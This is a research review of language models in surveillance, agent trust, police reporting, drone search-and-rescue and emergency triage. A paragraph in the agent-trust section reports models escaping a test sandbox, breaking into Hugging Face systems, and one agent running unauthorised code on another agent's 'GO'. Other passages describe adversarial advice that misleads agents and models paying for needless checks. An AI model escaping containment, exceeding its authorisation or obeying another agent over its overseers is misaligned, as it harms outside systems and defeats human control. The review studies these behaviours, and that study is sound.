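Recent models differ widely in how often they answer "cannot tell" when a photograph can't answer a question about a person. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked questions such as whether the person was likely to pose a security threat. A face can't settle that, so only "cannot tell" counted as sound. On nine questions about threat, crime and legal roles, GPT-5.2 gave the sound answer 86.4% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision 7.0%. Qwen3-VL did worse than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, scoring 45.7% compared with 82.8%.

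Llama 3.2 Vision also shows why equal treatment is not enough. When asked questions about people's roles and status that couldn't be answered from a face, it gave an unsupported answer 99.0% of the time, and this rate differed by only 0.7 percentage points between demographic groups. An audit that looked only for differences in that rate would have passed the model.

Video gives a model more information, but small models face a steep trade-off between false alarms and misses. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four small models could tell if a single frame from a surveillance video showed a particular crime, and compared their answers with human labels for 5,909 frames. Qwen2.5-VL raised a false alarm on only 6.4% of the frames without a visible crime, but it detected just 25% of the crimes in the other frames. InstructBLIP detected 95% of the visible crimes,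 but it raised a false alarm on 82% of the frames without one. The other two models fell in between.

### A thousand innocent people for nine threats

Even error rates much better than these produce mostly false alarms when threats are rare. Suppose 100,000 people pass a checkpoint and 10 of them are real threats. A system detects 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 9 threats, misses 1 and flags about 1,000 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a threat is

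P(threat | flagged) = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the base rate (0.0001), d is the detection rate (0.9) and f is the false alarm rate (0.01). The result is 0.9%, or about 1 in 112.

This system is right about 99% of the people it assesses, but a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.99% of them. For at least half of the system's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 innocent people.

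The next table applies the frame-by-frame error rates that Cavasin and colleagues measured to the same crowd.

| System | Threats found, of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical system | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.5 | 6,400 | 0.04% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.1 | 17,800 | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 7.8 | 55,000 | 0.01% |
| InstructBLIP | 9.5 | 81,900 | 0.01% |

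These figures are only illustrations, because the models judged single frames and not people. Many of the harmless frames came from just before or after a crime, which makes them unusually hard to judge. Qwen2.5-VL did much better on 50 ordinary videos. When asked about one type of crime at a time, it raised at least one false alarm in 1.5% of checks, close to the hypothetical system's 1%. But a real system would look for many types of crime at once, and each added question is another chance for a false alarm.

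A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose it has the same error rates and assesses only the people already flagged. It would again flag about 8 of the 9 threats and 10 of the 1,000 innocent people, so nearly half of the final flags would be correct. A second language model reading the same faulty description would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, so it would help less.

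Whether 1,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. Having someone review a video takes a minute, but an armed response can kill someone. The false alarms may also affect the same people repeatedly. A consistent system that flags a commuter because of how they walk or dress will probably flag them every morning.

### Agents that trust too easily, or check too much

The surveillance results mostly concern unwarranted suspicion. Software agents can also be too trusting, which in a security system would let a threat through. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites with malware, choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam, and picking a safe repair for faulty code. Another model, GPT-5, had the right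 answer and sent suggestions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

Without advice, the agents solved 67% to 74% of the tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. When asked, the agents could often tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (best possible step), they rated the misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and the helpful ones 0.54. But they often followed misleading advice when they weren't separately asked to evaluate it.

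The simplest remedy, a sentence in the prompt warning that the advice might be manipulative, recovered 18.1 points under misleading advice. A more elaborate one, called a vigilance harness, recovered 36.4 points.

1. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends.
2. A separate query, which doesn't include the adviser's arguments, estimates the action's value, v, from −1 to 1.
3. The program uses v to update λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is.
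4. Another query chooses an action without any advice.
5. If the two actions differ, the program follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ, the agent's estimated success rate on its own.

Both remedies made agents worse at using honest advice. The warning lowered success by 15.6 points and the harness by 17.2. This may be because a single good suggestion raises λ too little. If λ starts at 0.5, then with the researchers' settings one suggestion of positive value v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4, so an agent with a τ of 0.7 follows the advice only if v is above 0.89. Two of the three tasks involved only one decision, so an honest adviser had no time to build a reputation.

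Some models make the opposite error and check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and must decide when to rely on it, test it or pay for protection. The rules and costs were explicit, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each of three stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

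In 32 scenarios, the models could pay to test their partner, but the best choice was to skip the test. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for it in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have lowered later costs even if they had been free. A security agent with this habit might hold up every visitor for an identity check whose result would not affect whether they get in.

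One model, Qwen3.8 27B, showed both faults. Misleading advice cut its success in the shopping task by 60 points, and it was among the six models that repeatedly paid for useless tests. This may be because Chu and Huang's prompts stated that the partner could fail and what protection cost, while Robinson and colleagues' agents had to think of doubting the adviser themselves. If so, making a model more suspicious in general would correct its misplaced trust but worsen its needless testing. Neither experiment used human partners, so both are indirect evidence of how a security agent would treat a visitor who says the manager has already approved the delivery.

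### Documented failures in 2025 and 2026

In the clearest real case, OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not report the user to the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued OpenAI that September for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

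OpenAI's explanation was that it had found no credible and imminent plan. The lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders overruled members of the safety team who recommended contacting the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. If that is right, the failure was in how people handled a warning they already had, and a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

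By February 2026, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, so it can now report someone who has not named a target, method or time. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) warns that this may catch more attacks but moves from reporting plans towards predicting what people might do. It proposes that companies normally report users only for imminent risks to an identifiable target, and handle other concerns with warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling. If companies report more users than this, the police may investigate people who were writing fiction, joking or venting, and users who need help may stop asking for it.

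False alarms of this kind are harder to document than misses. An attack makes the earlier warning newsworthy, but someone the police question over a misread joke may never learn that software was involved. A count of known cases would therefore make such systems look too reluctant to report people, even if wrongful reports were far more common than misses.

An incident in July 2026 shows misplaced trust between machines. During a security test, OpenAI's internal models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Robinson and colleagues describe one agent that had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

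### Whether to predict danger at all

Some critics hold that a system should never predict danger from group traits such as religion or ethnicity, however accurate it becomes. Base rates partly support this view. Suppose 20 in 100,000 members of one group are threats, twice the rate among other people. Then 99.98% of the group's members are harmless, compared with 99.99% of everyone else, so a rule that flags the whole group would be wrong about almost all of them.

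That argument would weaken if predictions improved, so "at any accuracy" also needs the moral premise that people should be judged by what they do. Someone who attracts suspicion by trying car doors can stop, but someone who attracts it by wearing a hijab can't escape it by behaving well. This objection would hold even if the risk score for the group were perfectly calibrated.

The records used to check such predictions can also be biased. If the police search one group more often, they will find more offences in that group even when all groups offend at the same rate. A model trained on those records will then appear accurate when it recommends searching that group again. Its measured accuracy does not justify the recommendation, because the extra searches produced the evidence.

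Traits and conduct are sometimes hard to separate. Being outside after dark is conduct, and it strongly affected the models' advice about doorbell videos, but a nurse who works night shifts has little choice about it. A rule against using group traits would also have to cover such proxies, or the system could still judge people by those traits indirectly.

Defenders of these systems reply that human guards and dispatchers already judge people by their appearance and are harder to audit than models. The first claim is well supported: Guey and colleagues cite research documenting racial and socioeconomic bias in police dispatch, and other work showing that call-takers differ in how much risk they see in the same types of call. The second claim is also reasonable, because researchers can give a model the same case hundreds of times with one word changed, whereas a guard would notice the test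 and might behave better because of it.

The ability to audit a system helps only if someone uses it and checks for the right thing. An audit of the doorbell models that covered only skin tone would have missed the neighbourhood effects. We also can't assume that a model starts out less biased than the people it replaces, since Lerman and Dover found stronger demographic effects in the models. And if an audit shows that religion raises a model's estimate of danger, the obvious response is to remove that effect, which is what the critics wanted. The reply is a good reason to audit guards too, but it doesn't justify letting a machine repeat their prejudices at every entrance.

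A more defensible system would report events, such as a person forcing a window, and stated plans, but not judgements of character. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* recommends something similar for chatbots, with companies publishing in advance which facts lead to a report. But recognising events is also difficult. GPT-4 gave 699 answers to the crime question about doorbell clips that showed a theft or break-in, and only 10 were "yes". On the British police recordings, the best system scored 63 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly reported events.

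## Predicting where a missing person has gone

Search planners have an advantage over security systems, because every successful search reveals where the person was. Rescuers have recorded those locations for decades, so researchers can compare a language model's guesses with real cases.

### From past searches to a probability map

The mathematics of searching began with a US Navy group that hunted submarines in the Second World War, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). The Coast Guard applied it to civilian rescue in the 1950s, and *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* notes that the first US National Search and Rescue Manual included it in 1959.

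On land, planners combine it with records of how lost people behave. *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior* (Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a database of more than 145,000 searches, which led to more than 30 categories of lost person based on traits such as age, mental state and activity. For each category, the records show how far from the starting point searchers found people, how long those people kept moving, and their condition when found. A lost hiker may follow trails and roads, while a person with dementia may walk in one direction regardless of terrain. The National Search and Rescue Committee's *Land Search and Rescue Addendum* (2011), the official US guidance, has a separate profile for dementia.

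Planners use these statistics, the terrain and expert judgement to give each part of the map a probability. If a team then searches square i and finds nobody, the square's probability p falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − p · d)

where d is the chance that the search would have found the person if they were there. Dividing every other square's probability by 1 − p · d makes the total 1 again. For example, an empty search with a detection rate of 95%, as over an open meadow, cuts a probability of 40% to 3%. In dense forest, with a detection rate of 55%, it falls only to 23%. A square that starts at zero stays at zero, however many other squares turn out to be empty.

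Stone, Keller and colleagues used this kind of updating in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, after two years of failed searches in the Atlantic. Their map accounted for the places already searched and guided the third year's search, which found the wreckage. Lost people may also move, so the software in *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (2019) adjusts its map for possible movement as well as failed searches. *Terrain-Informed UAV Path Planning for Mountain Search* points out that allowing for movement matters more with drones, which can start searching while the person is still walking.

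### How the drone-search system works

Language models can help searchers interpret clues. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), for example, a drone detects what may be a damaged blue bicycle, and an LLM correctly identifies it as relevant to the search for a lost person. Zhang and colleagues give an LLM a much larger role in their simulated search for five hikers.

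1. The clues give the last sighting, at the trail fork, and the group's destination, an overlook in the northeast.
2. The software uses the clues to retrieve behaviour profiles, which give walking speeds on and off the trail and total ranges: 4 to 5 km for children, 6 to 9 km for average adults and 15 to 30 km for experienced hikers. It also retrieves a rule of thumb that lost people head for water.
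3. The LLM reasons about each person's movements and gives priorities to up to 50 of the 784 squares. The rest get zero.
4. The optimiser sends the drones to the ten highest-priority squares that every waiting drone has enough battery to search.
5. Each drone searches its square for 50 to 120 seconds and tells anyone it finds to stay there. The results go into the next prompt, which says that an empty search lowers a square's priority but doesn't prove that nobody is there.

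The LLM writes a new list each round, without using the updating formula. If its response is unreadable twice in a row, a fallback gives every passable square the same priority for that round.

### What the five successful runs show

With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the LLM, the system found all five people in all five runs, on average about 18 minutes after the drones took off. None of the six methods without an LLM completed a run.

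| Method | Uses the clues | People found, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the map row by row | No | 0 |
| Go to the nearest least-searched square | No | 0 |
| Update a map that starts out uniform | No | 0 |
| Sweep rows in order of a clue-based map | Yes | 2.6 |
| Follow a fixed clue-based map | Yes | 2.8 |
| Update a clue-based map after each search | Yes | 3.0 |
| LLM with optimiser | Yes | 5.0 |

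The last non-LLM method is the most serious competitor, because it used the clues and allowed for movement and failed searches. It found three people every time. But the researchers built only one clue-based map, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

The five runs were also more like repeats of one search than five different searches. They had the same terrain, clues, destinations and walking speeds, and differed in details such as which way people wandered after arriving. Even five independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

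The choice of LLM made a large difference. Qwen3 Max also completed every run, while Qwen Flash completed none. Among the better models, the share of responses that prioritised impassable ground predicted success poorly. It was 26.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 29.4% for Qwen3 Max, but 12.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which left one run incomplete.

A search could succeed without a good first guess. In the run used to compare first maps, none of Qwen3 Max's ten top-ranked squares contained a hiker, but they extended along the trail towards two of the groups, and the drones found everyone in later rounds. Qwen Flash never recovered this way, although 40 rounds allow up to 400 drone visits, enough to search half the map once. The fallback for unreadable answers never ran in Qwen Flash's five failed searches, because the model's answers were wrong but readable.

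### The people missing from the test

The simulated hikers' behaviour largely matched the retrieved profiles. The parent and child walked at 0.5 metres per second (the child's profile range is 0.4 to 0.7), the couple at 0.8 (0.7 to 1.0) and the experienced hiker at 1.0 (0.9 to 1.3). All of them favoured marked trails, and the parent and child headed for a pond, which fits the rule about water.

The LLM couldn't simply copy the answer from its input, because it received no information about the simulated routes and two of the three groups went somewhere other than the destination in the clues. It also completed four of five runs without the retrieved profiles, so it may have learned similar patterns in training. But the simulation included no atypical people, so the results provide no evidence about people who don't fit the profiles.

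**A child who hides.** Suppose the seven-year-old gets separated from the parent, is frightened by the drones and hides under a bush near the fork. An hour after the last sighting, the speeds in the profile would put a walking child 1.4 to 2.5 km along the trail, so the LLM will probably prioritise squares there. Even a drone sent to the right square may miss the child. If the software assumes a 55% chance of detection but the bush cuts the real chance to 10%, an empty search lowers the square's probability from 40% to 23%, when it should fall only to about 38%. The drones would then move away from the child.

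The retrieved profiles cover only children, average adults and experienced hikers. If the LLM treats someone with dementia as an average adult, it will probably favour the trails. Someone who walks straight into the forest at 0.5 metres per second will be 1.8 km (about seven squares) away after an hour. The 50 listed squares cover only 6% of the map, so this person could easily be outside them. Adding a dementia profile would help only if someone has diagnosed or reported the condition.

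Researchers could test such cases without new field data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulate lost people using six strategies: moving at random, following routes, keeping to one direction, staying put, climbing for a better view and backtracking. Testing the drone system against each strategy would show which kinds of behaviour it can't handle.

### A minimum probability for every square

Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how long a search should take on average. It rests on the result that the chance of a given person still being missing after c rounds is at most

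(1 − ρ · d)^c

where d is the lowest detection rate and ρ is the lowest chance, in any round, that the chosen squares include the person's. If ρ is 20% and d is 55%, this chance falls below 10% after 20 rounds. But if the person's square keeps getting zero priority while ten listed squares remain available, ρ is zero and the formula gives 100% forever.

The usual remedy is to reserve a small share of the probability, ε, for the whole map:

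q = (1 − ε) · w + ε · b

Here w is the LLM's priority for a square, rescaled so that the priorities add up to 1, and b is the square's probability on a background map. The simplest background map gives every square the same probability.

This makes recovery possible, but it can be very slow. Suppose ε is 10%, the LLM rates its 50 squares equally, and each search has an 80% chance of detecting a person who is there. Each listed square starts at about 1.8% and each unlisted one at 0.013%. Ten drones would have to search the whole list four times, taking 20 rounds, before any unlisted square ranked higher. They would then need another 73 rounds to cover the other 734 squares. In the simulation, the drones' batteries ran out after 14 to 33 rounds with the six methods that didn't use an LLM.

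A background map based on past searches works better because it concentrates the reserve in plausible places. If records of lost children gave the hiding child's square 1.25%, a drone would go there after ten rounds instead of possibly dozens. The rule-based map in *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* could serve as the background map. The reserve delays finding typical hikers only slightly, because the drones still search the LLM's top-ranked squares first.

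The background map can also show when to doubt the LLM's list. In the example, the places on the list start with 90% of the total probability. This falls to 64% after the drones search them once without finding the person, and to 26% after a second failed search, so the person is probably somewhere else. The software could then bring in the fallback or alert a planner, even though the LLM's answers are still readable.

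For this to work, an ordinary program has to keep the probability map from round to round. If the LLM can rewrite the map each time, it may rank the same empty squares highest again. *A Consensus-Driven Multi-LLM Pipeline for Missing-Person Investigations* (Castillo and Mukkamala, 2026) describes a more cautious arrangement for missing children. Language models judge how plausible each search zone is, and a fixed formula combines that score with the zone's existing priority and size. The formula's result is never exactly zero. If the labelling fails or has low confidence, the zone gets a neutral score.

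Even a sound map doesn't guarantee a timely rescue. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves that an optimal plan's true chance of success approaches 100% as search time approaches infinity, but a lost child may survive only a day or two.

### Evidence from real searches

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could predict where missing hikers were found, using 65 real cases. An LLM received a terrain map marked with the search's starting point and had to name the one spot where searchers were most likely to have found the hiker. The researchers compared a plain prompt with four that directed the LLM towards human movement and prominent features, such as trail junctions and shorelines.

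The best of these prompts reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all cases. It helped more in the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature, reducing the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. In the other cases, such prompts usually made predictions worse. A rescuer can't use this distinction to choose a prompt, because GPT-5.5 classified the cases using maps that showed where the hiker was found.

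An error of 2.4 km is about ten squares on the drone system's map. Aharon and colleagues didn't compare the LLM with a distance-ring map, so it isn't clear whether the LLM was better than this older method. The 65 cases came from Hashimoto and colleagues, who had excluded anyone found within 1 km of the starting point. The sample contains only hikers, and nobody who hid or stayed close by.

Software can also check an LLM's predictions against past cases. *Post-Hoc Knowledge Grounding for Verifiable Multi-Agent Search and Rescue Decision Support*, by Tan, Kurfess and colleagues, compares simulated GPT-4 predictions about terrain and the person's condition with about 12,000 past searches. In one example, the prediction places a 72-year-old with dementia in mountainous terrain with 85% confidence. Only 8% of 1,247 earlier dementia cases ended in that terrain, so the software flags the prediction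 for a human to review.

Overall, 51.6% of the predictions were right, compared with 71.0% of those the software accepted. Part of this gain probably comes from the records alone, because the software is designed to accept predictions that match at least 70% of similar past cases. GPT-4's own confidence was almost useless as a filter. It was mostly between 75% and 95% whether or not the prediction was right, and accepting only predictions with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 51.6% to 52.3%. This suggests that Castillo and Mukkamala's neutral score for low-confidence answers would miss many errors.

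Checking predictions against past cases can make the search worse for atypical people. Only 58.8% of the rejected predictions were wrong, so the software also rejected many correct ones for being unusual. About 100 of the 1,247 people with dementia were in the mountains, and the software would flag a correct prediction about any of them. Using the records to add places to the search is safer than using them to rule places out.

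### Who gets found first

A search that maximises the number of people found can still neglect particular groups. Brandão (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, simulated a drone that used census data to search densely populated parts of Oxford for disaster victims. Many students lived near the drone's base, while older people lived farther away and were more spread out. The chance of being found therefore depended strongly on age and ethnicity, although the drone was not instructed to favour any group.

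Making the route fairer by age reduced the total number of people found, and no route that Brandão's method produced matched the city's age distribution exactly. Some fairness rules were harmful. Requiring the route to find equal numbers of men and women could lead to fewer finds of both than requiring it to match their shares of the population. For example, a route that finds 40 men and 40 women satisfies the equal-numbers rule, while one that finds 50 men and 55 women breaks it but finds more of both.

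Searching by predicted behaviour creates a similar conflict. The drones first reach people who follow the trails, while those who behave unusually wait longer. The average number of people found can hide this delay, so tests should also report how often and how quickly the system finds each kind of lost person.

Brandão notes that rescuers often give priority to those at greatest risk. The drone system sets priorities only by where people are likely to be, so a fit 22-year-old counts as much as a young child. A planner could multiply each probability by the urgency of the person's need. But if an LLM estimated the urgency, group labels could affect its estimates, as they did in the rescue-priority prompts discussed earlier.

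### Drones that assess casualties

Some researchers want drones to help assess people as well as find them. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha et al., 2026) proposes using a vision-language model to summarise casualty information and coordinate drones under human supervision. Seven participants monitored a simulated mission for about five minutes with the model's help and without it. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the model, and rated it highly for trust.

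The experiment didn't measure whether the model assessed casualties correctly, so it can't show whether that trust was justified. A model that confidently described an unconscious person as resting might also make the operator's job feel easier. Before anyone used the model to rank patients, a better test would compare its assessments with those of medics who had examined the same people.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured performance as well as workload. Ten drone operators attempted ten simulated disaster scenes with each of four methods. The LLM-based method cut completion time by about 64% compared with traditional command interfaces and raised the success rate by 7%. Operators had to confirm each plan before the drones carried it out, and the researchers claim that this completely removes the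 risk of errors introduced by the LLM. But an operator can confirm a safe, sensible flight plan that sends the drones to the wrong place. The test also simulated survivors as motionless heat sources, so it didn't include anyone who wandered off or whose body heat was hard to detect.

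## Judging who needs medical care first

A casualty found by a drone joins other patients in the queue at the hospital. Triage nurses usually decide who is treated first, working quickly from a short conversation and a few measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. Several research groups have tested whether language models could also make these decisions.

### Five levels of urgency

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels.

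| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment immediately |
| 2 | High-risk, confused or drowsy, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, will probably need two or more types of resource |
| 4 | Stable, will probably need one |
| 5 | Stable, will probably need none |

Levels 1 and 2 depend on how much danger the patient is in, while levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources their care will need. Blood tests and a CT scan count as two resources, and crutches or a repeat prescription count as none. A model that confuses levels 3 and 4 has usually misjudged how many tests the patient needs, but one that confuses levels 2 and 3 may have missed a dangerous condition such as a stroke.

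Under-triage (a miss) means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage (a false alarm) means rating them as more urgent. Under-triaged patients wait while their illness gets worse. Over-triage mainly harms other people in the queue, who wait longer for a bed or a scanner. They are hard to identify afterwards because no record connects their wait to somebody else's unnecessary scan.

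### How often nurses are wrong

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. It compared each nurse's rating with what then happened to the patient. Under-triage included, for example, cases where a patient rated 3 went on to need life-saving treatment, while over-triage meant that a patient rated 2 or 3 used fewer than two types of resource.

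Nurses chose the wrong triage level in 32.2% of visits. The level was too urgent in 28.9% of visits (over-triage) and not urgent enough in 3.3% (under-triage). But among patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses had put 34% at level 3, 4 or 5. Such patients are rare, so under-triaging a third of them adds little to the overall error rate. Of those who needed life-saving treatment within an hour of arriving, 39% got level 1, 47% got level 2 and 14% got a less urgent level.

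These figures slightly overstate the nurses' errors, because some patients get worse after triage in ways nobody could have foreseen. They also apply to version 4 of the index, which is no longer the latest.

After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged, and Black men were 41% more likely than white women. The under-triage rate also varied threefold between hospitals.

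Simple software might prevent some of the misses. Among the level 3 patients whom the researchers counted as under-triaged because they needed an urgent drug, about half had received concentrated sugar solution. More than half of those were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. A program could flag such patients for an early blood sugar test without using a language model.

### Language models against older software

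*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with older methods on three sets of cases. The first column of the table covers teaching cases from the ESI handbook. The second covers 580 patients at a Korean hospital, with the older methods trained on 689 patients from a different hospital. The third covers 1,000 patients from American hospital records, with 10,000 earlier patients for training.

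| Method | Handbook | Korean patients | American patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | – | 47.2% | 56.4% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | – | 34.2% | 21.0% |
| BioBERT with a small neural network | 28.7% | 33.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 78.7% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past cases | 82.0% | 71.8% | 67.8% |

The researchers' conclusion that LLMs substantially outperform traditional methods depends on the setup. With only a prompt, GPT-4o was about as accurate on the American patients as logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates LLMs, and less accurate than BioBERT, a small language model for medical text. The older methods also ran on default settings. XGBoost's 21% accuracy is close to what random guessing among five levels would give, so it was a weak baseline.

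Most of GPT-4o's advantage came from adding past cases. For each new patient, the software found the 120 earlier patients with the most similar complaints, kept the 40 whose vital signs were closest, and put those cases and their ratings into the prompt. This raised accuracy on the Korean patients by almost 20 percentage points.

The American figures are hard to interpret because the nurses' ratings were treated as the correct answers. If those nurses erred as often as the Californian ones, a perfect model would agree with them only about 68% of the time, which is also GPT-4o's best score. A model could also reach that score by reproducing many of the nurses' mistakes. The Korean results are more trustworthy because three experts later re-rated those patients.

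GPT-4o also assigned level 1, the most urgent level, less often than the nurses did. Only 0.6% of visits in California got level 1, so a model that never assigned it would lose almost no overall accuracy. But if the Californian figures are typical, nurses already assigned level 1 too rarely, and a model that assigns it even less often would delay care for the patients who need it soonest.

### Which patients the models favour

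Lee and colleagues also had seven models rate the same patients under 12 combinations of sex and race. The largest gap they highlight came from GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. No model rated white men as the most urgent group.

Sax and colleagues found roughly the opposite among nurses, who under-triaged Black men most. Lee and colleagues suspect that training models to behave well caused the reversal, much as Guey and colleagues suspected for emergency police calls. A model with this bias would cancel out the nurses' bias only if the two were equal in size and affected the same patients.

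Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step cut the gap between those two groups from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, a model trained to reason, showed no significant differences. However, o3-mini was less accurate than GPT-4o on the American patients when both had only a prompt (49% against 57%), though more accurate on the Korean patients.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine*, that covered more kinds of patient background. Researchers at the New York hospital group gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income ones.

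Some groups got more care than the medical facts justified. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the study, reports that models sent Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. Extra care can delay the care a patient needs, since someone with chest pain who is sent for a psychiatric assessment may wait longer for a heart test. The ratio alone doesn't show how common the problem was, because a sevenfold increase would raise a rate of 0.5% to 3.5% but a rate of 10% to 70%.

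Choosing a larger model or a medical one doesn't reliably help. In Aljohani and colleagues' study of children's triage, one version of MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, changed its rating by at least two levels in 55% of the tests that added a note about race or language. The much smaller model with extra training on triage cases never did so.

That smaller model's ratings still changed with details that didn't affect how ill a child was. It rated 10.5% of the children as less urgent when a note mentioned a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% when the note mentioned a weekday. But explicitly describing the department as crowded lowered fewer ratings than describing it as quiet, so the model hadn't simply learned to ration care.

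### A model trained to copy the nurses

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for bias in nurses' past decisions, starting with more than 140,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux.

1. They trained a model, Mistral NeMo 12B, to predict the level that the nurse had recorded.
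2. A second model rewrote each test record with the patient's sex swapped and the medical details unchanged. Two reviewers checked 750 rewrites, including some from American records, and found none that had altered the medical content beyond minor slips.
3. The trained model rated both versions.

In Bordeaux, the model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the less urgent rating to the female version than to the male one. In the American records, the difference was 2.2 points. Swapping the sex changed 8.4% of the ratings in Bordeaux and 28.2% in the American records, but most of these changes cancelled each other out, which left the smaller net differences.

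The test measures how the model responds to a patient's sex, which the researchers treat as indirect evidence of how the nurses responded. Two results give this interpretation some support. A model trained only on the hospital's records showed a similar but weaker pattern. The effect was also concentrated in records made by female nurses and close to zero in those made by male nurses, which would be surprising if the bias came entirely from the model's general training.

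Other results make this reading less certain. The model tended to rate patients as more urgent when the researchers swapped the patient's sex only in the written notes, and as less urgent when they swapped it only in the sex field, in whichever direction they swapped it. Apparently a contradictory record can shift the rating. The researchers say their method raises hypotheses about nurses but doesn't establish how nurses behave at the bedside.

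The source of the bias matters less to a hospital that wants to use such a model, because the model would apply the bias to new patients either way. Removing all mention of sex from the American records and retraining the model eliminated the average gap between men's and women's ratings and slightly increased agreement with the nurses. But removing this information could lead to worse medical judgments if, as Lee and colleagues point out, some conditions cause different symptoms in men and women.

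### An ambulance as a sign of severity

A model can also treat groups differently because of how they travel. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 proxies, including insurance, housing and means of transport, on 220 patient records. GPT-4o mini rated each patient without the proxy, with a favourable version of it and with an unfavourable one. For three-quarters of the proxies, the two versions produced significantly different ratings. Some other proxies moved the rating in the same direction whether the wording was favourable or not, so mentioning the subject was enough to change the rating.

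GPT-4o mini rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level. The model would therefore tend to put white patients ahead, even without information about anyone's race.

The size of this effect depends on two differences. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but 40% of one group and 25% of the other arrive by ambulance. If a model raises the urgency of a share u₁ of ambulance patients and a share u₂ of those who come by car, the gap between the groups is

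(0.40 − 0.25) × (u₁ − u₂)

Aljohani and colleagues supply realistic values for the second bracket. Adding a note that a child had come by ambulance, with advance notice from the crew, made Qwen2.5-7B raise the urgency of 27.6% of the children, compared with 11.1% for a note about a private car. The gap between the groups would then be about 2.5 percentage points. The version trained on triage cases raised the urgency of 4.3% and 1.7% of the children, respectively, which would reduce the gap to 0.4 points.

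Zhang's test is weak evidence for the size of the effect in hospitals. It used one small model that is now several generations old. In the ambulance wording, the patient had also struggled to find transport, and a delay in reaching hospital could be a medical reason for more urgency. The comparison by race relied on nurses' ratings, so patients with the same recorded level may not have been equally ill.

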